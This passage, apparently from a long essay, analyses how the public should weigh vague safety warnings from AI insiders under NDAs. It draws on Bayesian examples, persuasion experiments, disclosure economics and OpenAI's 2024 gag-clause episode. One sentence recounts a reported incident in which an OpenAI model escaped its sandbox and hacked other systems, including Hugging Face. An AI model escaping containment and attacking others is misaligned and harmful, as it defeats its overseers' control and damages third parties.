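| No real problem | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 10% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, 100 have a serious failing, 400 have an ordinary dispute, and 500 have no real problem. An insider gives a vague warning at 60 of the companies with a serious failing, 160 of those with an ordinary dispute, and 25 of those with no real problem. So of the 245 companies where an insider gives a vague warning, 60, or about 24%, have a serious failing.

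The warning more than doubles the probability of a serious failing and cuts the probability that nothing is wrong from 50% to 10%, but an ordinary dispute is still by far the most likely explanation.

Now suppose the speaker is perfectly honest and never mistaken about whether a problem exists. Such a person never gives a warning without cause, so the 0.05 in the bottom row becomes 0, and the probability of a serious failing rises only from about 24% to about 27%. A warning from this speaker rules out "no real problem", but it doesn't show whether the problem is serious or mild, because honest people resign over both and may describe both in the same words.

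An unknown engineer is a weaker source but might make a more specific claim, such as that the company released its Heron model nine days before the safety team had finished testing it. If the probability of hearing such a claim is 0.3 given a serious failing, 0.02 given an ordinary dispute and 0.01 given no real problem, the probability of a serious failing rises to about 70% once the claim is heard.

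If the failing is real, the engineer's specific claim is less likely to appear than the vague warning (0.3 against 0.6). It still moves the listener further because it has a higher likelihood ratio. The specific claim is 15 times as probable if there is a serious failing as it is if there is only an ordinary dispute (0.3 divided by 0.02), while the vague warning is 1.5 times as probable. But the vague warning lowers the probability of "no real problem" slightly more, to 10% compared with nearly 12% for the engineer's claim, because an unknown engineer is more likely to have made the story up.

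The results depend heavily on a few assumptions, most of all the 0.4 chance that a researcher would give a vague public warning over an ordinary dispute. If this particular researcher has stayed through many such disputes without complaining in public, 0.1 is more realistic. The same vague warning then raises the probability of a serious failing to 48%, and perfect honesty raises it to 60%. Restraint therefore matters much more than honesty here, and listeners can sometimes judge it from a person's record. Leike's record is hard to interpret because his long private disagreement with OpenAI's leaders suggests restraint but is also what an ordinary dispute looks like.

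The result for the specific claim depends just as much on the 0.02 estimate. Someone who thinks that aggrieved employees often present ordinary disputes as scandals might use 0.1 instead, and the engineer's claim would then raise the probability of a serious failing only to 40%. The prior matters too. A listener who starts at 30% for a serious failing, 40% for a dispute and 30% for no problem ends at about 51% for a serious failing after the original vague warning. Two reasonable people who agree entirely about the speaker can therefore hear the same warning and reach very different probabilities.

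Several vague warnings add up, though slowly. With the table's figures, a second warning from an equally credible insider raises the probability of a serious failing to about 36%, and a third raises it to about 46%. This assumes that the speakers formed their views independently. Warnings from three members of one team who had talked every day for a year would add much less.

Hahn and colleagues show more generally why credibility and content cannot stand in for each other. In their model a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener isn't sure which. The probability of a report, if the hypothesis is true, is then an average over the two cases:

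P(report | h) = P(report | h, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | h, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

Doubts about a speaker limit how far even excellent details can persuade. Suppose a listener is 50% confident in a claim and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable. Suppose also that an unreliable source is equally likely to affirm or deny the claim. The source would then affirm the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The listener's confidence should therefore rise no higher than 80%, however conclusive the evidence the source describes.

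The content of a warning also limits its strength as evidence. If the words "safety has taken a backseat" are only 1.5 times as likely to come from a company with a serious failing as from one with an ordinary dispute, that ratio stays at 1.5 even if the speaker is perfectly reliable. For stronger evidence, listeners need either some of the missing details or more knowledge of the speaker, such as how readily that person complains.

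### Experiments on credible sources

Bayes' rule describes how people should respond to a source, and psychologists have tested how they do respond. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on disputed topics. One was about whether a practicable atomic submarine could be built yet. Some students were told that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for Pravda. The other three topics had similar pairs of sources, and each article's text was the same whichever source was named at the end.

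The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings of an article. Hovland and Weiss calculated the net change in opinion as the percentage of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage after which a student had moved away. It was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. Students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz answers correct, so they took in the articles attributed to distrusted sources such as Pravda but were less often persuaded by them.

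This is good evidence that credibility persuades, but weaker evidence that it can replace details. Every article contained plenty of facts, so no trusted author had to make up for missing ones. The experiment also had no neutral source, so the gap may come from people rejecting a bad source and not from a good one persuading them more, as Hovland and Weiss point out. The contrast was also extreme, since few listeners regard a departing researcher and an AI company's spokesperson as differently as Yale students in 1951 regarded Oppenheimer and Pravda. On one topic, the future of cinemas, the distrusted source (a gossip columnist) was even slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine.

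Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, came closer to the question by varying the arguments as well as the source. They played 145 University of Missouri students a recording which proposed that all students should pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some believed the recording was based on a report by a high-school class, and others on one by a national commission under a Princeton professor. The strong version of the recording gave statistics and other data. The weak version relied more on quotations, opinion and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half the students heard that the exam might start the next year, and so affect them, and the other half that it might start in ten years.

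The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher means more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

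Among students who might have to take the exam, the source's expertise made almost no difference. Good arguments persuaded them about as well from the high-school class as from the commission, and weak arguments failed even when they came from the commission. Among students whom the exam would never affect, expertise tended to matter more than the quality of the arguments. Weak arguments from the commission persuaded them nearly as well as strong ones from the commission, and at least as well as strong ones from the high-school class.

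So credibility replaced good arguments only for people with little at stake. Chaiken (1980) had found something similar in an experiment where a likable or dislikable speaker gave either two or six arguments. The number of arguments mattered more to involved listeners, and the speaker's likability mattered more to the others. Petty and colleagues criticised that design because people can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them. Their own experiment avoided this by using eight arguments in every version.

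Most people who read AI warnings in a newspaper have no decision to make about OpenAI, and may think dangerous AI is many years away. They are probably like the students whose exam was ten years away, so a famous name may be enough to persuade them. A legislator drafting a bill or a graduate with a job offer is more like a student facing the exam next year, and will want reasons. If this is right, vague warnings from credible people mostly persuade those who are least likely to act on them.

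These results call for caution because the eight groups averaged about 18 students each, and the result for expertise only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A weak argument also differs from a missing one. Hearing a bad reason, such as the story about the author's friend, may hurt the speaker's case more than hearing that a contract prevents the speaker from giving any.

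As a check, Petty and colleagues asked the students to rate how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The commission scored 6.8 and the high-school class 5.7, a gap of 1.1 points. Authors with strong arguments scored 7.6 and those with weak arguments 4.9, a gap of 2.7 points. The quality of the arguments affected the ratings more than the author's actual expertise did. An insider who has to leave out the reasons therefore loses some credibility, at least among listeners who don't already know the person.

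Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales to read short dialogues in which, for example, one person told another that a drug was safe. The claim rested on either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about it in either the journal Science or a circular email. Students rated how convinced the other person should be. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. Combining the better source with more experiments raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if reliability multiplies the value of the evidence.

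A further experiment asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates about their own beliefs. They read a message, from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email, saying that an energy drink called Fizz would increase their energy. The strong version gave test results, the middling version gave endorsements from athletes, and the very weak version said that the bubbles tingled and that the name suggested energy. The source made a clear difference only to the middling version. The email did about as well as the watchdog with the strong version, and the watchdog had no significant advantage with the very weak one.

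A vague insider warning probably belongs in the middle group, where credibility mattered most, because it is largely a judgement from someone in a position to know. The watchdog's endorsements did about as well as its test results, with no significant difference between them, so people in this setting did let a good source make up for missing data. But each combination had only 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A soft drink is also a rather low-stakes subject, so the result would fit the pattern among the Missouri students who would never sit the exam.

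### How credibility wears off

Hovland and Weiss tested their students again four weeks later. The trusted sources had lost 10.7 points of their net effect and the distrusted ones had gained 7.4, leaving them at about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the delayed gain of a distrusted message the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss's explanation was that people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it, and so stop rejecting it.

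The sleeper effect does not occur reliably. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it notoriously hard to obtain or replicate, and ran 16 experiments to find out when it occurs. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the existing studies and found that people became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason to distrust them had made a strong impression at the start. The increase was greater among people who were more able or more motivated to think about the message.

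A company may answer an insider's warning by calling the person a disgruntled former employee. If the warning contained good arguments, people may remember them after they forget the smear. A vague warning gives people fewer arguments to remember, so its author has less reason to hope that it will become more persuasive over time.

Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, reported that weak arguments from a credible speaker can also become more persuasive over time. They propose that the weak arguments at first make people doubt the message, but people later forget how weak the arguments were and remember that a credible person supported the conclusion. A reader might recall years later that OpenAI's head of alignment had resigned over safety, but not that he gave almost no details.

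Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect where people always think of the speaker when they think of the issue. Leike's warning seems to fit this description, since much of its content was that someone in his position had given it. His credibility may therefore last longer than Oppenheimer's did in an article about submarines. Nobody has tested this for AI insiders, and people could remember such a warning with more confidence than its evidence ever justified.

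### The secrecy heuristic

An insider under an NDA may have another advantage, because people tend to value information more when they believe it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) demonstrated this in three experiments about US foreign policy. The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is that secret information is probably good information.

Their published summary gives no figures, but *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a forum user's repost of a press article, does. In one experiment, 97 Americans played advisers to the State Department and decided whether the United States should support certain foreign politicians, after reading one good thing and one bad thing about each. Some believed that the bad information was secret and the good information public, and others believed the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the bad information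 was secret and 3.01 when the good information was secret.

In another experiment, 56 students read two real government papers from the 1990s that argued for opposite conclusions about a sale of military aircraft. They rated the quality of the paper from the National Security Council, which advises the president, 8 out of 11 on average when they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. The researchers, whom the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, say most people thought that whichever paper had been "classified" was more accurate and better reasoned.

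These participants could read the secret material, but an insider's audience cannot. The remaining experiment is more relevant because Travers and colleagues asked people to evaluate other people's decisions. People viewed a decision more favourably when it was based on secret information. A resignation is a decision of this kind, and a researcher who says "I can't tell you what I saw" invites the public to judge it the same way.

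*Unnamed but Reassuring* reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples in which messages from anonymous officials could raise support for a government's covert action more than messages from named sources. The paper attributes this to what people inferred about the action's chances of success, not to the politics of the officials or the audience. However, those messages were meant to reassure, and most of the AI insiders relevant here gave warnings under their own names.

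If the secrecy heuristic applies to AI insiders, it makes their warnings more persuasive but not better evidence. Employees sign an NDA when they join, before they know what they will see, so having signed one is almost no evidence either way about whether they later saw a scandal. The NDA gives listeners a reason not to hold the missing details against the speaker, but no reason to assume that those details are shocking.

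### Experiments on warnings about AI

Recent research on communicating AI risk has mostly compared messages, not speakers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of human extinction has not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This fits the earlier finding that people pay attention to arguments when an issue affects them. But messages about jobs and extinction differ in subject as well as concreteness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of detail.

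Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held that July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The account that appealed to all of them began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it) and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophes. Because the incident is specific and public, listeners can look it up without trusting any insider. However, the focus groups cannot show how much it added to the account's appeal, because nobody heard the account without it.

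*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

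The event shows that people can change their minds a lot in one evening, but not whether the speakers' credibility was the cause. Newcomers may have moved more than experts because they trusted the speakers while experts judged the arguments. They may also have moved more because more of what they heard was new to them, which is a reasonable basis for a larger change of mind. The audience had chosen to come, everyone heard the same speakers, and there was no comparison group, so the event can't separate these explanations.

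Researchers have varied the messenger for other claims about AI, for example by comparing a scientist with a journalist as the source of claims about its environmental impact. But no known experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests a warning from an insider whose contract forbids giving details, so everything here about such warnings is inferred from studies about atomic submarines, university exams and energy drinks.

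Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing people the same accusation from either a former head of safety or an unknown engineer, with or without details. They could tell some readers of the vague version that a contract prevents the speaker from saying more, and others that the newspaper cut the details for lack of space. Both explanations account for the missing details, but only the contract implies that they are secret. If readers told about the contract believed the speaker more, the secrecy heuristic would be the most likely reason.

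## What listeners can infer from silence

Most people who leave an AI company say nothing in public about how it treats safety. OpenAI had hundreds of former employees by May 2024, and few of them had openly criticised its approach to safety. How reassuring that is depends on who was free to complain, since a reckless company ought to produce many complaints only if its former employees can speak. For more than forty years, economists have studied when silence is informative.

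### The unravelling argument

*The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions silence reveals almost everything. Suppose every AI company takes the same safety test and gets a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. A company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one, and it wants the public to think its score is high.

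1. If every company kept quiet, the public would guess 50 for each of them.
2. Companies with more than 50 would then gain by publishing, so they publish.
3. The public now knows that a silent company scored 50 at most, and guesses 25.
4. Companies between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, which lowers the guess to 12.5, and so on.

Companies with middling scores publish them because silence would group them with companies that did worse. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only when silence means a score of 0.

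The argument fits companies better than their former staff. When Leike wrote that his team had struggled for compute, OpenAI could have published how much the team received. A generous figure would have embarrassed him, but the company's executives answered in general terms. Listeners who accept Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning should suspect that the figure was not generous. They shouldn't be sure, because the argument assumes that publishing does the company no harm, and a company may not want its rivals to know how it divides its compute.

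### When the silent party cannot speak

Unravelling stops partway if some of the silent parties have nothing they can disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, modelled this for company managers. Investors in his model know that a manager may not have received any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass as uninformed.

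A contract that forbids disclosure has the same effect. Suppose a quarter of the companies in the example can't publish their scores because of an agreement with the testing firm, and that this has nothing to do with how well they did. The public knows the proportion but not which companies they are. The companies that are free to publish will now do so only if they scored above 33. The silent group then has two halves of equal size: companies that cannot publish, which average 50, and companies that would rather not, which average about 17. The average of the whole group is 33, so a company with exactly that score gains nothing by publishing. In general, if a share p of companies cannot publish, the cut-off is

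100 × √p / (1 + √p)

This is 0 when p is 0, which is complete unravelling, and it approaches 50 as p approaches 1. A listener who forgot that some companies can't publish would guess 0 for every silent company, which would be 33 points too low on average.

With former employees, listeners who forget about the contract make the opposite error and think too well of the company. Employees who leave alarmed have more reason to speak up than those who leave contented, so silence from someone free to speak is mildly good news about the company. Silence from someone who signed a gag clause isn't evidence either way, but a listener who doesn't know about the clause will take it for contentment. OpenAI's secrecy term made this mistake likely by hiding who had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* called former employees' silence "easy to misinterpret" as a sign that they had no notable criticisms.

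### Ten silent leavers

To see how large the mistake can be, suppose ten people have left a company's safety team. Each, if free to speak, would publicly criticise the company with probability 0.3 if it has a serious problem and 0.05 if it doesn't.

One free person's silence then has a probability of 0.7 if there is a serious problem and 0.95 if there isn't. That favours "no problem" by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1, which is weak evidence. But if the ten people decide independently, the ratios multiply, and ten silences favour "no problem" by (0.95/0.7)¹⁰, or about 21 to 1.

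Now suppose nine of the ten signed a gag clause and will keep to it. They would stay silent whatever the company was like, so their silence has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Only the tenth person's silence counts, which makes the combined ratio 1.4 to 1 again. A listener who started at 50% for a serious problem should end at about 42%, but would end at about 4% if they thought all ten were free to speak.

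| What the public sees | If the other nine are free | If the other nine signed a gag clause |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are silent | 21 to 1 for "no problem" | 1.4 to 1 for "no problem" |
| One speaks out, nine are silent | 2.6 to 1 for "no problem" | 6 to 1 for "serious problem" |

The second row matters more for insider warnings. With these figures, nine colleagues who are free to speak but stay silent outweigh one who speaks out, so a listener should become more confident in the company. If the nine signed a gag clause, the same warning is fairly strong evidence against the company. Kokotajlo was in something like this position, since he had refused to sign but most people who left had signed. Listeners who wondered in early May 2024 why so few of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him did not yet know that most of them had promised not to.

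These results assume that the ten people decide independently. Friends who leave together may agree to keep quiet, or each may wait for someone else to speak first. In the extreme case, nine people copy the tenth, and ten silences provide no more evidence than one. The calculation also assumes that every leaver would have known about a serious problem, which is doubtful in a large company.

The 0.3 may also be too high, since Hilton described a reluctance to join a controversy. If a free leaver speaks out with probability 0.05 when there is a serious problem and 0.01 when there isn't, ten silences favour "no problem" by only 1.5 to 1. In that case, the silence of OpenAI's former staff was always weak evidence that the company had no serious problem, and the gag clause hid less information than the 21 to 1 figure suggests.

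Listeners could have been careful even before they knew the clause existed. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the company gags everyone who leaves, whether or not it has a serious problem. Ten silences then favour "no problem" by only about 5 to 1, because a single company policy would explain all of them. At a 50% chance, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. So a modest suspicion of a company-wide gag removes most of the reassurance, and more silence from other leavers hardly restores it.

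### How people read silence in experiments

Real listeners don't do these calculations, and experiments on what they do instead appear to conflict. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what senders had withheld. The senders seem to have known this, since their expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

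The same credulity may explain why film studios don't show critics films they expect to be panned, an example from Luca in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015). Audiences ought to be wary of a new film with no reviews, but they generally go to see it anyway. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what they can infer from silence.

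Receivers became more sceptical when they could learn after each round of a repeated game what a silent sender was hiding. People who follow news about AI companies rarely get this feedback. They may wait years to find out what a company or its former staff kept back, if they ever do.

John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, found that people can also judge silence very harshly. In one experiment, participants chose between two possible dates who had been asked about bad behaviour, such as whether they had ever made a false insurance claim. The dates could answer on a scale from "Never" to "Frequently" or decline to answer. Participants much preferred someone who had answered every question to someone who had declined some, even if the first person had admitted to behaving badly often.

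Silence can make people trust someone less without making them assume the worst about what that person is hiding. John at first expected people to assume the worst, as she says in the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), but the results did not support this. In another experiment, two job applicants had to give their worst ever exam grade. One wrote "F" and the other did not answer. Participants guessed that the second applicant's worst grade was significantly higher than the first's, yet they trusted the second applicant less and preferred to hire the first.

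The effect also appeared when money was at stake. One player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all. Players sent less to partners who had declined to answer questions.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies mostly measured different things. Jin and colleagues found that people are too trusting about a hidden fact, while John and colleagues found that people severely judge the person who hides it. A listener can make both judgements at once, as the participants who read about the exam grades did.

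The silences also differed in kind. John's applicants had visibly declined to answer a direct question, whereas she points out that an interviewer who never asks about drugs won't notice that a candidate hasn't mentioned them. Harvard Magazine suggests another difference, that people distrust individuals who withhold information but give businesses the benefit of the doubt. This is plausible, although the game Jin and colleagues used was too abstract to show how people treat real companies.

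Most people who leave an AI company are never asked about it directly in public. Few listeners notice their silence, and those who do may take it as a good sign. But reporters will ask a researcher who has already given a warning what happened, and each refusal to answer may reduce trust in the researcher. Saying that an NDA forbids the details should help, since *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* reports that people judge hiding harshly when the person chose to hide. Someone under OpenAI's secrecy term could not have given this explanation for refusing to criticise the company, so the refusal would have looked voluntary.

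These experiments dealt with people's own secrets, such as drug use and infections. Listeners may judge an employee who keeps an employer's secrets more kindly, since some would see that as loyalty.

What listeners already think of the company also affects how they interpret its silence. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which receivers also had some outside information about the sender, called a public signal. Senders disclosed less as the signal became more favourable, and receivers who heard nothing from the sender made guesses closer to the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, good enough to change people's minds but too rough to replace the missing information. A reputation for caution could work like this for an AI company.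 If outsiders already think the company is fairly safe, they will interpret its silence favourably, and it will have less reason to publish its test results.

### Employer reviews after states limited NDAs

A laboratory game can't show how much employees would say if their contracts allowed it. The best evidence comes from three American states that restricted NDAs after the #MeToo movement revealed how companies had used contracts to conceal sexual harassment. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) examined what employees then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, often anonymously. They use "broad NDA" to mean any contract that stops workers from sharing information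 generally, including the non-disparagement clauses that this text treats separately.

Sockin and colleagues' 2022 working paper relied on differences in NDA use between industries. An earlier survey had found that NDAs covered 57% of American workers, from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, reviews should change most in the industries with the most NDAs, and only in the states with new laws. The researchers therefore compared how much reviews changed in high-NDA and low-NDA industries, then compared that difference with the same difference in states without new laws.

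The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main results:

- Average ratings of employers fell by about 6%, mostly because of lower ratings for firms that already had poor ones.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The "Cons" section of reviews became about 8% longer, while the "Pros" section stayed the same length.
- Ratings of different firms in the same labour market became more spread out.

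Sockin and colleagues think ratings fell because people were reporting bad experiences they would previously have kept to themselves. Workplaces could instead have got worse, but the unchanged "Pros" section counts against that. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also supports the first explanation. It found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that employers filled vacancies faster. If conditions were improving while reviews became more critical, the earlier reviews had probably been too favourable.

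In the 2022 version, the new laws also made reviewers about 20% less likely to conceal details about themselves, such as their job title, and the effect was larger for more negative reviews. Job seekers find a review more credible when they know something about who wrote it. Contracts had therefore reduced both the number of complaints and the credibility of those that people did make.

The working paper attributes 20–30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before the laws, had a similar but temporary effect. Some workers may have spoken up because NDAs were in the news, without knowing that the law had changed.

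The results still give some idea of how much contractual silence can hide. A 6% fall would take a rating of 3.5 stars to about 3.3, so reviews before the laws were flattering but still useful. The wider spread in ratings may be more important. Sockin and colleagues argue that broad NDAs let bad employers "pool" with good ones, so that the two look alike from outside. They call their evidence on this point suggestive and somewhat noisy in the 2022 version, but the logic applies to AI companies too. If every company's former staff are silent, outsiders can't use that silence to tell a company that takes safety seriously from one that doesn't.

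The effect may be smaller at AI companies, however. Reviewers on Glassdoor can stay anonymous among thousands of colleagues, while an AI company could easily guess which of ten former safety researchers had written something. The laws also protected only reports of unlawful conduct. Giving a safety team less compute than it wanted is not unlawful, so such a law would have done little to protect a warning like Leike's.

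### Canary statements

Changing the law takes years, but former employees can make silence easier to interpret by saying whether they are free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed this soon after Piper's first report. It included an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreement, but only 5 had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. It invited anyone who was not under such an obligation to say so in a comment or an email, and promised to record each reply on a public spreadsheet as a canary statement, meaning a public statement that the person is free to speak.

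The name comes from the warrant canary. American authorities can order a telecommunications company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to tell anyone. Some companies therefore posted notices saying they had never received such an order. A company that later received one could take its notice down, and attentive readers would understand why.

A warrant canary is a notice that must be posted in advance, because its removal is the signal. Nobody at OpenAI had posted one before signing, so the proposal relied on comparing people. One supporter explained in the discussion that if Bob and Joe say OpenAI has released them and Alice says nothing, her silence becomes more conspicuous.

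How much listeners can infer from a missing canary depends on how many people free of gag clauses post one. Suppose 90% of free people post a canary, and nobody under a gag clause does. A missing canary is then ten times as likely from someone under the clause as from someone who is free. If only 1% of free people post one, it is just 1.01 times as likely, and listeners learn almost nothing from it.

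OpenAI's rate was probably close to the lower figure. Piper was confident that the company had released nearly everyone, partly because about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her they were free. Most people who received the release email made no public comment. If she was right, the 5 public statements among some 500 people show mainly that people who have been released rarely say so publicly.

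Some former employees had a particular reason not to say they were free to speak. Like the one who had to ask permission to mention his release, they could criticise OpenAI but could not say that they had ever been barred from doing so. A listener who assumed that anyone free to speak would say so would have wrongly counted them as gagged. Others, according to Hilton, were still deciding what to say, or worried that the company could retaliate in other ways.

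The post's writers were more concerned about former employees who now worked in AI policy or safety testing, including some in senior government posts. They argued that these people had a strong interest in showing their independence, so their silence was harder to explain. This is a fair point, because canaries should be more common in that group. But such suspicion can easily be wrong. Three of the people originally listed in such positions replied that they had never signed the agreement, and the writers removed them. Until they replied, an outsider could not have told them apart from people who had signed.

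Companies could also write contracts that defeat canaries. Warrant canaries are usually thought to work in the United States because the government has much less power to make people lie than to keep them quiet. One commenter, who was not a lawyer, doubted that private contracts have the same limit. A future agreement might require a departing employee to tell anyone who asks that they are under no restriction. The commenter found it hard to imagine a company suing someone for failing to lie, and thought a court might refuse to enforce such a term. A simpler term would forbid people to say whether an agreement exists. Another commenter said Australia had passed a law that blocked some warrant canaries this way. If every departing employee had signed such a term, none could post a canary, and comparing them would reveal nothing.

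Where people can post canaries, these statements may also help the company. If all ten leavers in the earlier example declared that they were free to criticise it but made no criticism, listeners could properly treat their silence as 21-to-1 evidence in the company's favour. An ordinary NDA would not weaken that evidence much, since it still allows criticism without details.

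## Whether a gag clause is evidence against the company

Once a company's gag clause becomes public, people can stop mistaking its former staff's silence for contentment. Many also treat the clause itself as a sign that the company has something to hide. We can test that inference against OpenAI's clause, which became public in May 2024, and a similar one at Google DeepMind, which became public in late 2026.

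### The week OpenAI's clause became public

Piper's first report appeared on Friday 17 May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. When Vox asked whether this was a new policy, the company said only that its statement "reflects reality". Christian called this denial cryptic in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*. That same spring, OpenAI's representatives had been telling departing employees that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

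Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the exit papers should never have mentioned cancelling it. He took the blame but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier.

Vox's second report, on Wednesday 22 May, made both men's statements harder to believe. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a letter that made vested units conditional on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Those documents contained the same threat to vested equity, and also let OpenAI reduce the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero. Vox asked how such clauses could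 have got there without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused but did not answer directly.

Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature is weaker proof than Gizmodo's conclusion implies, since chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers and may not read every page. The case against Kwon is stronger, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

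Executives took questions from staff about the clause that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce any other non-disparagement terms they might have agreed to. OpenAI took six days to go from denying that there was a problem to withdrawing the clause for most people.

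### The complaint and the senators' letters

By July, OpenAI insiders had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. A letter of 1 July, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, urged the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

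Piper had reported that former staff could not criticise OpenAI in public, whereas this complaint was about whether they could report wrongdoing to the government. OpenAI's release of 2024 allowed people to give information to agencies, so the complaint's strength depends on what the company's other contracts said and how employees understood them. The complaint was also an allegation, and the fact that the SEC received it proved nothing about OpenAI.

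Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July with twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. They then asked him to confirm that the company would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to drop any other term that could punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. On 31 July, Kwon pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, and that it would devote the 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years", in the words of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

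Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, sent his own letter the next day. Grassley (2024) discussed the contracts alongside a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. The evidence about the tests came from employees who had talked to the Post, and someone who had never heard of the contracts could have found it just as troubling. But a reader of the letter could easily conclude that the contracts had been hiding the rushed tests.

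He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers would be much better evidence than the contracts alone, since a refusal would show that OpenAI had blocked a particular disclosure.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

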